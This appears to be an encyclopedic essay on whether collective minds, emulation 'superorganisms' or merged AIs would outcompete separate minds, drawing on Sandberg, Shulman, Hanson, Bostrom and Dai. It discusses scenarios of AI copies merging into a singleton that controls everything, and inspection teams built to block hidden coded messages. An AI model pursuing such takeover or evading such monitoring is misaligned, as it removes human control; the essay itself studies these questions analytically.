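# Collective superintelligence and individual minds: would merged minds take over, and could separate ones survive?

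## What a collective mind would be, and where the question comes from

Some writers on the long-term future expect that minds able to link directly with one another, or to copy themselves, would join into collective minds and outcompete everyone who stayed separate. *Individualistic upload societies realistic?*, a message to the Extropy mailing list, argues that if joining makes for more efficient work, joined minds will "dominate the economy and outcompete any who choose to remain as individuals". Other writers doubt this because separate minds can coordinate through trade and law, they try more things, and they might persist beside a dominant collective much as bacteria persist beside animals. In *We, Borg*, the Swedish futurist Anders Sandberg observed that single-celled organisms and solitary animals are still the norm on Earth, even though multicellular bodies and hives live among them.

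### The terms

A *collective mind*, commonly called a "hive mind", is a system of minds linked so closely that it acts, and perhaps experiences, as one. Sandberg preferred the word "borganism", which arose from the popularity of the television series *Star Trek*. He defined it as an organisation of formerly autonomous beings who have merged their wills into one collectively conscious being. The minds that make up a collective mind are its *units*. Sandberg did not call them individuals, because they have lost their individuality, and he did not call the whole an individual either, because a borganism can be divided. *Distinct agents* keep their own goals, memories and decisions and deal with one another through speech, trade, law or conflict.

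Sandberg suspected that no sharp line divides separate minds from a collective one. People can share their intentions by talking. A richer link would let them share their reasons too, and an even richer one would let them share the train of thought behind those reasons, so the borders between them would gradually fade. Even then, in his account, the linked minds could keep different memories, values and personalities.

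Much of the debate concerns minds that do not exist yet, such as *emulations* ("uploads" in older writing), software copies of human brains that would think as the originals did. Because they are software, they would be easy to copy. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considered how emulations would treat other copies of the same person, and argued that evolutionary pressures would favour *superorganisms*, groups of emulations ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Biologists use the same word for colonies of ants and other highly social animals. In *Superorganism*, Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala (2012) explain that writers on emulation can use it for scans of many different people as well as for many copies of one. A superorganism need not be a collective mind, because Shulman's definition depends on what the members will do for the group, and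 copies who shared thoughts only in words could meet it.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a *collective superintelligence* as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's notes on the book, contrasts this with his two other kinds. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster, and a quality superintelligence does intellectual work that humans can't do in practice. A collective one improves when someone adds more intellects or organises them better, and it is strongest on work that can be divided into parts. Bostrom's present-day examples of collective intelligence, quoted in *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), include firms, gossip networks, academic communities, countries and humankind.

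Collective bodies such as companies can be clever and slow at once. In an example from the reading group's notes, somebody steals chewing gum from a Target shop, and an employee reacts about as fast as any person would. The company applied its own intelligence long before the theft, when it set its procedures and hired someone to be there.

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), requires a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem using 2010 technology. The report allows that one such system might consist of millions of instances running in parallel. Neither this definition nor Bostrom's requires the parts to merge, so a market of separate agents would qualify if it performed well enough.

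### Two scales of unity

The philosophers Danaher and Petersen, in *In Defence of the Hivemind Society*, offer the most useful way to describe how merged a group is. They begin with two senses of "hivemind". In the broad sense, a hivemind exists wherever individual agents together form a further agent of some moral significance, so most people already belong to several. In the narrow sense, the members have dissolved into the collective, with no moral value of their own, and nobody could recover them as separate beings. Danaher and Petersen think the difference is one of degree. They also count any group of two or more people as a society, so a hivemind could be as small as a couple.

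They then measure integration along two axes. *Rational unity* is the degree to which a group forms a single rational agent by sharing beliefs, desires, intentions and deliberation. *Phenomenological unity* is the degree to which its members share the same experience, such as seeing, hearing or feeling the same thing. A group's place on either axis depends on how long its members stay unified and how much they share during that time.

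A company sits partway up the rational scale because its staff adopt and pursue its goals and plans together. Danaher and Petersen draw on philosophers of group agency to argue that when people integrate deeply enough, what the group does can't be reduced to what each member does. Quarrels within the firm don't rule this out, since a single person also has conflicting desires. A company's size does count against it, because the unity of large groups is often tenuous and temporary, whereas intimate partners can sustain joint agency for long periods. Calling a typical state one agent "frequently stretches credulity". People still say that a country wants something, and *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) uses that example to examine when such talk is justified. On the phenomenological scale, a company is at or near zero, because each employee has a separate experience, even of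 the same meeting.

An ant colony is harder to place on the scale. Its members work for the common good with little regard for themselves, which suggests great unity of aims, but no ant knows what those aims are. *Hive and Distributed Mind* (Matthews, 2023) quotes the biologists Bert Hölldobler and Edward O. Wilson, who stress that a colony has no overseer and no caste of brains with a master plan, and that its order comes from the separate programmed responses of its members. Any deliberation must therefore happen between the ants. Sandberg cites research that treats their chemical trails as a cognitive map laid out on the ground, but acknowledges that others deny that hives have a collective mind at all. So the colony scores high on the scale for what it does but low for shared beliefs and intentions. Nothing in these accounts suggests that ants share experiences.

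In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) describe a hypothetical process in which artificial connections develop between two or more brains. The result could fall almost anywhere between separate minds that communicate better and a single merged mind. They compare a full merger to a split-brain operation in reverse, since the real operation cuts the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Of the four cases, this is the only one in which scientists can at least sketch a mechanism that might raise phenomenological unity well above zero. A bodily link alone does not guarantee such unity, or make two people agree. Danaher and Petersen mention Chang and Eng Bunker, nineteenth-century conjoined twins who shared part of a body but had very different personalities.

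The Borg of *Star Trek* rank at the top of both scales. They are bionically augmented humanoids who share one mind and absorb every intelligent species they meet, and they are the standard picture of a hivemind in the narrow sense. Yet even they have some internal structure. The film *First Contact* (1996) introduces a Borg Queen. In *Borg... sounds swedish*, a mailing-list post written after watching the film, Sandberg (1997) guessed that she manages the flow of information and breaks ties between groups of units that have reached different conclusions, rather than ruling the Borg.

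Fiction and futurism also describe many partial mergers. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), returned to "mindplex", a term he had coined more than a decade earlier for a network that has its own consciousness, will and memory while its members keep theirs. He thought some form of mindplex was much more likely than the Borg.

### Merging and dominance

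Merging minds and conquering others are separate properties, though the Borg, who do both, have encouraged people to treat them as one. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) supplies the term for complete dominance. A *singleton* is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, and so would a superintelligent machine that nobody was strong enough to threaten. A democratic world republic would also qualify, even if its citizens had never joined minds and pursued disparate goals, as the citizens of liberal democracies do now.

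Minds could also merge without taking over. Two people with joined brains would form a collective mind without ruling anyone. Several large collective minds could share a world and compete in it. Sandberg imagined borganisms that link up to talk, each using some of its units as a firewall to prevent a total merger. Genewein and colleagues likewise write of "one or more super-collectives".

One of Bostrom's cases is borderline. If all sufficiently advanced individuals and cultures came to accept the same values, he would count them together as an agency, and therefore as a singleton, even though only their agreement connects them. They would have considerable rational unity but no phenomenological unity.

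Evidence on one of these two matters may establish little about the other. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, and he pointed to the long historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. But the people brought together at each step kept their own minds, so the trend is some reason to expect world government and hardly any reason to expect minds to merge. Similarly, if engineers joined two brains, they would show that merger is possible, but not that the merged pair could outperform two good colleagues working together.

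### From Stapledon to the DeepMind report

Related ideas go back to Plato, who compared the ideal city to a human mind. Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), described the sovereign as an artificial agent made of many people. Sandberg traces the hive mind as a recurring theme of science fiction to two novels that Olaf Stapledon published in the 1930s. In *Last and First Men*, the designers of a new human species want a higher order of mind but cannot let a single brain grow beyond a certain weight, so they build it from many specialised brains that radiation unites telepathically. In *Star Maker*, planetary minds join into galactic minds, which take part in a universal one. In several of Stapledon's worlds, a person remains an individual while also being part of the planet's mind.

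Later novelists imagined different ways of joining minds. In Theodore Sturgeon's *More than Human* (1953), a handful of gifted children serve as the head, arms and voice of one being. In Stephen Baxter's *Coalescent*, an ancient religious order in Italy slowly becomes a human hive, and in Ramez Naam's *Nexus*, a drug made of nanostructures connects people's brains. Western writers mostly portrayed the hive as frightening, and Sandberg notes that they often used it as an allegory for communism or for the anonymity of industrial life. The Borg belong to that tradition. Danaher and Petersen describe them as the ultimate affront to the individualist humanism that *Star Trek* is based on.

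Futurists took the Borg more seriously than the scriptwriters had. In his 1997 post Sandberg argued that assimilation is an *evolutionarily stable strategy*, meaning one that a small group of dissenters cannot displace once most of the population follows it. Borg who stopped assimilating others would themselves be assimilated. He concluded that once a substantial part of a civilisation became Borg-like, it would absorb the rest. The argument depends on a large unstated premise, taken from the film, that the assimilators can overpower whomever they meet. In *We, Borg* Sandberg is more cautious. He still thinks borganisms would have a practical and economic advantage on large classes of problems, but he doubts that they would drive out every other way of living.

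Emulations then gave the argument a different basis, because copies of one mind might trust and understand each other without telepathy. Shulman's paper made that case in 2010. The economist Robin Hanson replied at length in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He treated Shulman's case as a supporting argument for the belief that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world.

George Dyson, a historian of technology, wrote a couplet about humanity's possible futures while drafting the introduction to his book *Darwin Among the Machines*. One line is about whether humans will remain one species or become many, and the other is about whether they will remain many minds or merge. The writer Kevin Kelly used these two questions as the axes of a grid in *Many Species, One Mind*, a post on his blog, The Technium.

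| | Many minds | One mind |
|---|---|---|
| **One species** | The "official future": people improve their genes, go on interbreeding and remain individuals | Electronic links join humanity into a superorganism |
| **Many species** | The world of *Star Wars*: humans fork into new breeds, some of them partly machine | Bodies diverge while millions of species share a mind; the Borg are the dark version |

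Kelly had favoured many species with many minds. After reading Dyson he moved to many species with one mind, which he also called the scariest of the four options and the hardest to contemplate. Dyson took it seriously because new species form by breaking connections while communication networks grow by making them, so species may tend to multiply while minds tend to unite. He added that human groups which cut themselves off, such as isolated religious communities, have generally failed. His father, the physicist Freeman Dyson, would have blamed the failure on lack of room and expected separate cultures to flourish in space. George Dyson was not sure, and both men were arguing only from analogy. Because the grid offers only one mind or many, it also has no place for a world of several collective minds, or for one in which a collective mind and a population of individuals coexist.

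Genewein and colleagues raise the same alternatives for artificial minds. One possible society of superintelligences, they write, would consist of very many fairly similar sub-agents that continuously share what they learn and cooperate extremely closely, in some ways like the Borg. Another would be a shifting, market-like order of very diverse specialists and generalists. They don't choose between the two, and think it more useful to ask which form would arise in which situation. They also leave open whether a group of near-identical language models can gain the synergies that human organisations get from specialisation.

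### Four questions

Whether minds can merge depends on the kind of mind and on what is being merged. Copying software is different from joining two brains, and minds might be able to merge their goals even if they can't merge their experiences.

To take over, merged minds would have to outdo separate agents that cooperate well and have the same resources and technology, which is harder than outdoing a single human.

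A collective mind could dominate while separate minds survive, because someone may lose the contest for wealth and power and still make a living.

The remaining question is whether the result would be good. Even complete answers to the other three would not settle it, because it depends on what people lose, if anything, when they stop being separate.

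## The argument that merged minds would outcompete individuals

Kaj Sotala set out the argument in February 2009 in *Individualistic upload societies realistic?*, using a passage from a draft of his book in Finnish. Most stories and discussions about uploaded minds assumed that they would live as separate individuals, because people do. Sotala doubted that a society of separate uploads would last.

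### Sotala's reasoning

He began with *distributed cognition*, a field that treats a group of people as one system for processing information. Its researchers had studied airliner crews. When flight control gives the captain a new altitude, the other pilots overhear it and start to adjust the aircraft before the captain has finished talking. If the captain misses a word, the co-pilot can repeat it. Some researchers also argued that a community, like a mind, is a cognitive architecture, because its social organisation largely determines how information moves through it.

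Sotala reasoned that if societies process information, the most competitive ones will be those that do it fastest and most efficiently. Brains process information well partly because their parts share so much with each other. Uploads could connect their minds in the same way and pass on knowledge without putting it into words. He expected that, with enough bandwidth, they would lose some of their individuality and meld into hive minds, and he thought computer programs might become part of these too.

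Joining minds in this way would take trust, since closely linked systems can do each other great damage, as computer viruses have shown. Copies of one person could join more easily. They could trust each other as much as they trusted themselves, and once somebody found a way for two copies to share knowledge, the other copies could soon use it. Unrelated minds might each need a custom-made link. Sotala concluded that if joined copies worked more efficiently, they would come to dominate the economy.

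Three years later, Sotala and Valpola were more specific about the gains. Only a person with deep knowledge of both economics and physics might notice that a phenomenon in one field is connected to a phenomenon in the other. An economist and a physicist could find the connection by explaining their work to each other at length, but they would first have to know that this was worth the time. If they shared one store of knowledge, they could spot the connection with little effort. Members of a group can also free-ride, doing less than they could in the hope that others will do the work. Joining minds could prevent this, because the members' own wishes would match the group's.

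Direct sharing would plainly help with problems like the economist's. It is harder to show that whoever shares most will win. The airliner's crew do well using only speech, and the co-pilot can correct the captain only because they have separate memories of the message. A society's success also depends on how many different things its members try, which researchers have studied using formal models of innovation by separate groups. Sotala did not explain why slower minds would lose their place in the economy altogether instead of just earning less. That conclusion requires an economy in which small differences determine who can afford to live.

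### Wages at subsistence

Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) had already described such an economy. He imagined a contract lawyer who has become an upload and doesn't mind whether there are more of her. Someone offers to pay for a copy, which would start without possessions, and perhaps owe money for its own brain and body, but could earn a lawyer's wage. If the original thinks such a life would be worth living, she agrees, and she keeps agreeing to further copies until wages fall to the lowest income she would accept for one. Other lawyers may refuse to copy themselves for so little, but this doesn't keep wages up, because a few willing lawyers can supply the whole market. Hanson concluded that wages would quickly fall to about the lowest that any one capable upload would work for, and that a large fraction of contract lawyers would be copies of that upload.

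Values would then evolve, because copying an upload passes on its values far more reliably than raising a child does. Those most willing to live on little would soon make up most of the population. Lenders would speed this up by seeking out capable people with extreme and pliable values, who would be the most likely to repay. Wages would stop falling when almost nobody capable thought a copy worth making for less, or when poorer workers would produce too little to cover even their lower living costs. Hanson thought selection would favour whatever gave a lineage the best long-term return, not the greatest possible poverty. People who made copies just because they liked having them would therefore become numerous for a while and then lose ground.

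All this could happen fast. On The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, Hanson estimated that an economy of emulations would double roughly every month, whereas today's economy takes about 15 years to double.

Shulman based his argument on this model. As long as an emulation could earn more than its computer rent, someone would make another copy, until wages equaled rent. A lineage with even a modest productivity advantage could then outbid the others for hardware, and self-concerned emulations who depended on wages could no longer afford to run. An emulation with savings or property would be safer, which matters a good deal for whether individuals could survive.

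A government could prevent this by limiting copying. Shulman thought such limits would be hard to enforce and expensive to keep. If economies doubled every few weeks, a country that allowed self-sacrificing emulations might gain most of the world's economic and military power before others had time to react. Hanson had also thought a national ban would only delay this, because another country would go ahead. Both therefore allow that a world government, or a strong enough agreement between states, could keep wages up and remove the pressure that the rest of the argument relies on.

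### Shulman's mechanisms

Shulman's superorganisms get many of their productivity advantages from their members' willingness to be deleted for the sake of the group. They do not need the direct links that Sotala described.

People work much better at some times than at others, because they get tired, distracted and bored. A superorganism could save one of its members at their best, start a fresh copy from that state whenever a short job came in, and delete the copy when it had finished. Shulman thought this might multiply productivity severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. For a longer job, a copy would first learn what it needed to know, and the group would then save it again and use the new snapshot for the remaining subtasks. Individuals who cared about their own survival would rather escape than be deleted.

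A group can gain only once from running everyone at their best, but it could keep improving their training without any such limit. A superorganism could teach thousands or millions of copies of the same person in different ways, test them, use the best as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. It could also alter the software to imitate drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Most of these experiments would leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, so nobody could run them at scale without deleting the failures. Some discoveries would work only for the person they were tested on, and others would also work for unrelated emulations. Shulman observed that the more specific the methods were to one person, the greater the superorganism's cumulative lead would be. Methods that worked on everyone would give it less of a lead, because rivals could adopt them.

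Deletion would also deal with value drift, the gradual divergence of goals among copies as they have different experiences. The group would test copies of a member in staged situations and inspect their software until it clearly understood their loyalties. Each copy would then work for a limited time and agree to be replaced by a fresh one before its loyalties could change. The group could thus produce any number of workers with the same motives.

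Shared motives would let the group limit how much it copies itself. Suppose a company has spent a fortune developing a better emulation. If the emulation reproduces as fast as it can, wages fall to subsistence and the company never recovers its costs. Patents and copyright would help, but the incentive to pirate emulations would be greater than for any software today, because emulation labour would be such a large part of business costs. Members of a superorganism could make fewer copies of themselves without needing a court to enforce the limit, and spend the profits on more experiments.

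Shulman had several reasons to think that people would accept such a life. Some agree with the philosopher Derek Parfit that psychological continuity matters, rather than personal identity as such. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Shulman acknowledged that the question did not cover copies who live side by side. Someone who considers deletion to be death might still accept it for a cause, as soldiers do. An emulation who cared only about her own descendants would also want them to care about one another, because if she values two copies equally, she does best when they value each other equally too.

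### War and treaties

Shulman's paper gives the example of a war between two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first will completely destroy the other, but retaliation will kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. Self-concerned individuals would regard this as a disaster, since each would face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could launch an attack that such individuals would not risk, because its members would think the loss no worse than everyday deletion, and it could replace its dead as fast as it could build hardware, using what it had won in the war.

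Hanson had played down the military importance of uploads in 1994. He wrote that soldiers with recent backups needn't fear death, but that this just makes military labour cheaper and gives little indication of whether attack costs more than defence. Backups also make Shulman's two powers less different, because an individual with a safely stored copy would not die for good. The superorganism would still recover more easily, because it could restore a whole lineage from one surviving template, whereas every individual would need their own backup and someone willing to pay to run it.

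Shulman thought that superorganisms could also keep the peace, and so might form a singleton. He described two states that distrust each other, each governed by copies of a different person. They want to ban a dangerous technology, but neither will let the other's inspectors in, because inspectors can spy. So they set up joint teams with copies from both lineages, and run the teams inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering. Each member can raise the alarm independently. Messages out of the program are readable by everybody and must be short, so that it is difficult to hide codes in them. The states also regularly reset the inspectors to a saved state, so that they forget any secrets they have seen. With enough such teams, many superorganisms could bind themselves into one world order. Shulman thought they would want to, because unlimited competition might otherwise gradually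 erode everything they valued.

These superorganisms would keep their separate values and rely on a treaty to stay at peace. So even Shulman turned to inspection and enforcement at the largest scale, a kind of coordination similar to what Hanson preferred at every scale.

### How a small edge compounds

A modest advantage can compound into a dominant market share. Suppose that superorganisms hold 1% of the market for emulation labour and separate minds hold 99%. The ratio of the two shares starts at 1/99 and grows by 5% with each cycle of earning and copying, so after *n* cycles it is 1.05ⁿ/99. The superorganisms have 99% of the market when this ratio reaches 99, which requires 1.05ⁿ = 99 × 99 = 9,801. This takes ln 9,801 ÷ ln 1.05, or about 188 cycles.

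However, keeping everyone's values aligned is a burden on the group, which must test its members, replace them before their values drift, and do without whatever the deleted copies had learned. If that burden exceeds 5% per cycle, the superorganisms fall behind.

| Gain per cycle | Cost of keeping values aligned | Net gain | Outcome from a 1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | 5% | Half the market after about 94 cycles, 99% after about 188 |
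| 5% | 4% | 1% | Half after about 462 cycles, 99% after about 924 |
| 5% | 5% | none | Stays at 1% |
| 5% | 7% | −2% | About 0.02% after 188 cycles |

These numbers are only an illustration, as nobody has measured the gain or the cost. They still show that the sign of the difference matters more than its size, because whichever side has even a tiny lasting advantage eventually takes nearly the whole market.

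The calculation also depends on wages being at subsistence level. A group that is 5% more productive grows 5% faster if its rivals only just cover their costs, because the group has a surplus to invest in new copies every cycle and its rivals don't. If wages were well above subsistence, everyone would have a surplus, and a thrifty lineage could outgrow a more productive one that spent its income.

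The example assumes that the advantage stays the same, but it could shrink if rivals copied the best methods or if a common type of mind became an easier target. The second possibility is an example of what evolutionary biologists call *frequency-dependent selection*. When one type dominates, others do well by exploiting its particular weaknesses, so the mixture stays diverse. *Autarkic Agency Will Likely Migrate Upwards* (2026), an essay on how minds might specialise and combine, considers this a possible barrier to complete unification, but suggests that very advanced minds would probably have few weaknesses serious enough to exploit.

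### Can a large group keep the same values?

Hanson begins his reply to Shulman on Overcoming Bias with a pattern in history and biology, where successful systems often enforce loyalty and shared values on a small scale but achieve much less of either on a large one. The parts of one brain agree more than the members of a family or a species do, and a team or firm is more united than a nation.

Hanson suspected that Shulman pictured a mind's values as a small file. A large system could store the same file in each of its parts using very few resources, and all the parts would want the same things. Hanson doubted that anyone could separate values so neatly from the rest of a mind. When parts of a system adapt to different local conditions, their values may change along with everything else, and it might take a lot of work to find and correct the differences. Identical values also wouldn't guarantee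 good coordination, because two copies with the same goal can still do the same job twice or act on different information.

The historical pattern is weaker evidence about copies than about people, since no firm or nation could restore its members to an earlier state. A copy that has existed for an hour has had little time to change its loyalties. Hanson's objection is much more serious for workers who need long experience, such as managers and researchers. The group loses what they have learned if it deletes them often, but if it keeps them, they drift, and it must test them again before using them as templates. In 1994 Hanson also predicted that an upload with a million copies would try even harder to differ from the others, in values as well as in other ways. He based this on a claim that identical twins who live together differ more than twins who grow up apart.

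Artificial minds might be able to share values more directly. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared cooperation between two AIs to cooperation between two companies. The companies can trade, which involves bargaining and enforcing contracts, or they can merge and then deal with managers and employees who have their own aims. Two AIs could build a third one that maximises a weighted average of their *utility functions*, which are mathematical descriptions of their goals, and then give it everything they own. They would only have to check the new AI once, while building it. Dai thought a whole society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton this way.

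Minds that could not merge might instead rewrite themselves to pursue a common goal, if they had a way to verify that everyone had done so, such as a trusted third party. Dai noticed that this process might stop when only two blocs remained, because no third party would be left. Shulman's joint inspection teams might get around that problem. Dai's whole proposal depends on goals that somebody can write down, average and install, so it is especially vulnerable to Hanson's doubt that values can be separated from the rest of a mind. That doubt is strong for emulations, because they are copies of brains that nobody fully understands.

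### Contracts instead of loyalty

Hanson's most damaging objection is that property rights, contracts and trade might cheaply deliver most of the gains that Shulman listed, without superorganisms. Farmers who could not get enough food from their land have long faced starvation, and more efficient farmers often replaced them, without anyone having to love the farming community above their own life. Emulations would have an advantage over farmers, because a person can agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy exists. The copy would start with certain resources, and its life would end when it could no longer pay for itself. This would favour people who accept such bargains peacefully, but Hanson thought they would need much less devotion than members of a superorganism.

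He also argued that superorganisms would need property rights to protect them from other people's copies, who might rob or enslave them. Once a legal system exists, extending it to dealings within a family of copies would take little effort compared with keeping everyone's values the same.

His 1994 article includes several such arrangements. Lenders could refuse credit to any upload whose copy had deliberately defaulted, or lend to the family as a whole. The law could hold all copies responsible for the crimes of any one of them, and families could insure themselves against that risk. A family that wanted to keep its wages up could set up a formal central process to decide how many copies to make. That would give it the same restraint that Shulman attributed to shared values.

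In *The Age of Em*, Hanson's later book about a world of emulations, employers usually copy whole teams together, and most emulations at any moment are temporary copies that will end after a short task. Reason's review of the book, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, calls these copies "spurs" and says that some might last only a couple of subjective hours. Hanson expects the society to be much more conformist and communal than today's, since most of an emulation's companions would belong to its own clan or to other long-established ones. He and Shulman predict many of the same practices, but they disagree about whether people would take part under contract or out of loyalty to a group, and about how large the loyal groups would grow.

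The 5% in the market example should therefore measure the advantage of superorganisms over their real competitors, separate minds who also use short-lived copies and peak states and who have good contracts. Even if superorganisms would do far better than a crowd of emulations who live like present-day office workers, their advantage over these competitors could be small, and the cost of keeping values aligned might be enough to cancel it.

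A contract only works if a copy whose time is up accepts its end, or if somebody can enforce it. On Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan raised a related difficulty by asking why employers who could choose a handful of people to copy from the whole of humanity wouldn't pick the most "robot-like", humble workaholics who are content to serve selflessly. Hanson similarly expected evolution to favour uploads who regard the end of a copy as no worse than forgetting a drunken party. Caplan's point makes Shulman's willing volunteers more plausible, but it does not prove that superorganisms would form, because a population chosen like that might be loyal to its employers, to its clan or to nobody in particular.

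Hanson argued that if future robots used the same laws among themselves as they used with people, people could live comfortably on their property. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai replied that AIs that could merge their utility functions would have no reason to use laws to keep peace with each other. The reply is sound for minds that have merged, but Dai assumes that merging is possible. Law and markets work for agents who want different things, and there are early signs that artificial agents can use them too. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes groups of AI agents that coordinate through market-like rules and gradually take on specialised roles.

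### One template or many

A superorganism stays united by repeatedly returning to the same saved mind. Hanson thought this would greatly reduce innovation. Copies that work at different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to combine that knowledge in one mind. The group would have to choose a single template that does fairly well at everything but might be much worse at each job than the best specialist. Hanson also argued that evolution has long been adapting human minds to loyal teamwork. Engineering them to be even better team members might reduce other abilities, such as mental agility.

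How much this matters depends on the work. In 1994 Hanson accepted that a large number of standardised workers might have an advantage in trades such as contract law, especially in building a reputation. He expected families of copies to do worse in trades that depend on creativity. A superorganism could avoid this problem by keeping a different template for each trade, but the specialists would then have different experiences, and the group would again have to make sure they all wanted the same things.

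Sotala's direct links would help Shulman's superorganisms most by letting copies pool what they learned, which would greatly weaken the objection. Hanson thought that people might one day understand the brain well enough to merge distinct copies, but only after the era he was describing had ended.

Merging may be a nearer prospect for AI systems. *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay written with the help of the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, describes a hypothetical company run by a central AI that constantly sends out specialised copies of itself and absorbs what they learn. *Your left brain doesn't trade with your right*, a post on LessWrong, similarly suggests that an AI that has mastered protein folding or contract law could pass on the relevant weights, the numbers that store what a neural network has learned. One reader wondered whether this would work for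 AIs that learn continuously, but still expected AIs to be much better than humans at sharing knowledge. Neither piece shows that minds can combine years of separate experience without losing some of it.

### How large the winner would be

Hanson replied that if shared values do give groups an advantage, groups with shared values should be somewhat larger than they are now, but that this is no reason to expect one of them to fill the world. He agreed that training would have some natural scale, at which all the workers in a range of jobs are copies of one intensively trained emulation. Those copies would agree on values more easily and so coordinate a little better, but he saw no reason why this should lead to much more coordination on larger scales.

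In the standard economic account, which goes back to Ronald Coase, a firm grows as long as it is cheaper to organise something inside the firm than to buy it from outside. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, applied this to artificial general intelligence (AGI). In human companies, coordination costs rise faster than the number of employees, which eventually stops the company growing. If every worker were an AI that wanted what the chief executive wanted, most of those costs would disappear, because they come from differences in values. On efficiency grounds alone, Dai saw no reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't control everything. He also thought that a country might nationalise its whole economy, put a single AGI in charge and outcompete countries that did not.

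Economies of scale are another reason to expect larger organisations. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* points out that an AI developer with twice the computing power can run twice as many copies of a model and also train a more efficient one, so its output more than doubles if prices stay the same. This favours big developers, but it doesn't require the copies to share values or work for one owner, since a developer could rent them out to thousands of competing firms.

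Dai's argument addresses only the inefficiency caused by conflicting aims. A very large organisation must also find out whether its plans are any good. *What fully automated firms will look like* accepts that AI firms will probably be much bigger than today's, but denies that one of them must take over the whole economy. Following the writer Gwern Branwen, it argues that internal planning needs an outside measure of success, which profits and losses provide in a market. A firm that grows too large may follow bad plans without noticing, because it has fewer competitors and customers to prove it wrong. This is a good reason to doubt that a single firm would be the most efficient arrangement, but a weaker reason to think that such a firm would never form, since an inefficient monopoly can still be powerful enough to keep others out. The essay gives its picture only a 25% chance of being roughly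 right.

*Autarkic Agency Will Likely Migrate Upwards* explains that better communication does not settle the matter either, because it reduces both the cost of trading with outsiders and the cost of coordinating insiders. So far, firms and states have grown larger, although one might have expected better communication to break them into tiny contractors. The essay also argues that if both costs fell close to zero, an economy of extremely specialised minds that depended on each other for everything would behave much like one organism, whether or not they were legally separate. Hanson's contracts could therefore eventually lead to a collective, even if its members never shared a thought or a goal.

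### Weaknesses inside a collective mind

Sandberg thought that the links between minds would create weaknesses, including the rapid spread of harmful ideas. He pointed out that memes, ideas that spread from mind to mind, do best where communication is intense. A destructive meme could therefore reach everyone in a collective mind very quickly, much like a computer virus. The collective could even produce one by accident during normal thinking. Sandberg doubted that any defence would be perfect, and suggested that a collective should keep some harmless memes as a kind of immune system.

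Another weakness is groupthink, in which a group becomes so attached to its consensus that it ignores unwelcome facts. A collective that has to keep its units in line will tend to discourage dissent, although dissenting minorities are often the best protection against groupthink. Sandberg thought direct links might also help here. If units could show each other the reasoning behind their opinions, the others could test that reasoning instead of arguing about the conclusion.

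The units may also take advantage of the group. People tend to work less hard in large groups when nobody can trace the results back to them. If a unit that kept some independence discovered how to live off the others, the trick could spread as fast as any other idea and weaken or dissolve the collective. The network would make it easy to monitor everyone, but Sandberg expected some forms of cheating to go undetected. Sotala and Valpola hoped that joining would end free-riding, but it would do so only if the units had no separate interests left.

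Even a collective with perfectly loyal members has to spend time on communication. If every unit keeps in touch with every other, the total traffic grows with the square of their number, and Sandberg noted that beyond some size, adding a unit reduces the total work done. If each unit spends 0.1% of its time on each of the others, for example, a collective of 500 spends about half its time communicating and gets as much done as 250 units working alone. A collective of 1,000 has almost no time left for work. A better design can avoid most of this communication. Sandberg described a network in which each unit communicates with only log₂ *N* others, where *N* is the number of units, so each member of a group of 1,024 has ten contacts. The members are then no longer all in direct contact, so some messages have to pass through several minds.

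### The premises that survive

The economic premise withstands criticism best. If people can copy minds cheaply and the law allows it, wages would probably fall until small differences in productivity determined which lineages grew. Even Hanson, Shulman's main critic, predicted this. The premise that copies would trust each other also holds up, at least for copies that live briefly and come from the same tested state.

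Sotala's premise that minds that share knowledge faster will outcompete others is true only up to a point, because sharing also spreads mistakes and takes time away from work. The economic argument also depends on digital minds being able to share knowledge directly, but whether they could is a question for neuroscience and engineering.

The weakest premise is that separate minds could not match what a superorganism does. Contracts might let them achieve most of it, and the market example could support either conclusion until someone estimates how much loyalty adds beyond contracts and what resources it takes to maintain. There is a reasonable case that groups of like-minded copies would become common and that some would be very large. But they would displace everyone else only if they had a lasting net advantage at every scale up to the whole world, and neither Sotala nor Shulman showed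 that they would.

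## Models of search by separate and connected agents

A lead in productivity lasts only until somebody finds a better method, so the contest between merged and separate minds depends partly on which discover more. Separate minds are well suited to *parallel search*, in which several agents try different solutions to the same problem at the same time. Economists, organisation theorists and philosophers of science have built formal models of parallel search, mostly for firms and scientists. The models are not about merged minds, but many compare groups that share everything with groups that share little.

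### What independence is worth

Suppose ten laboratories are looking for a cure and each has a 20% chance of finding one. If their attempts are independent, all ten fail with a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so at least one succeeds about 89% of the time. If they all follow the same approach, and so all succeed or all fail, they find a cure only 20% of the time. On average, two laboratories succeed in either case. Independence helps because one cure is enough, and ten laboratories that all find the same one have wasted most of their work.

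Independence increases the risk of disaster when a single failure is enough to cause one. If each of ten laboratories has a 10% chance of accidentally releasing a deadly virus, the chance of at least one release is 65% if they fail independently and 10% if they always fail together.

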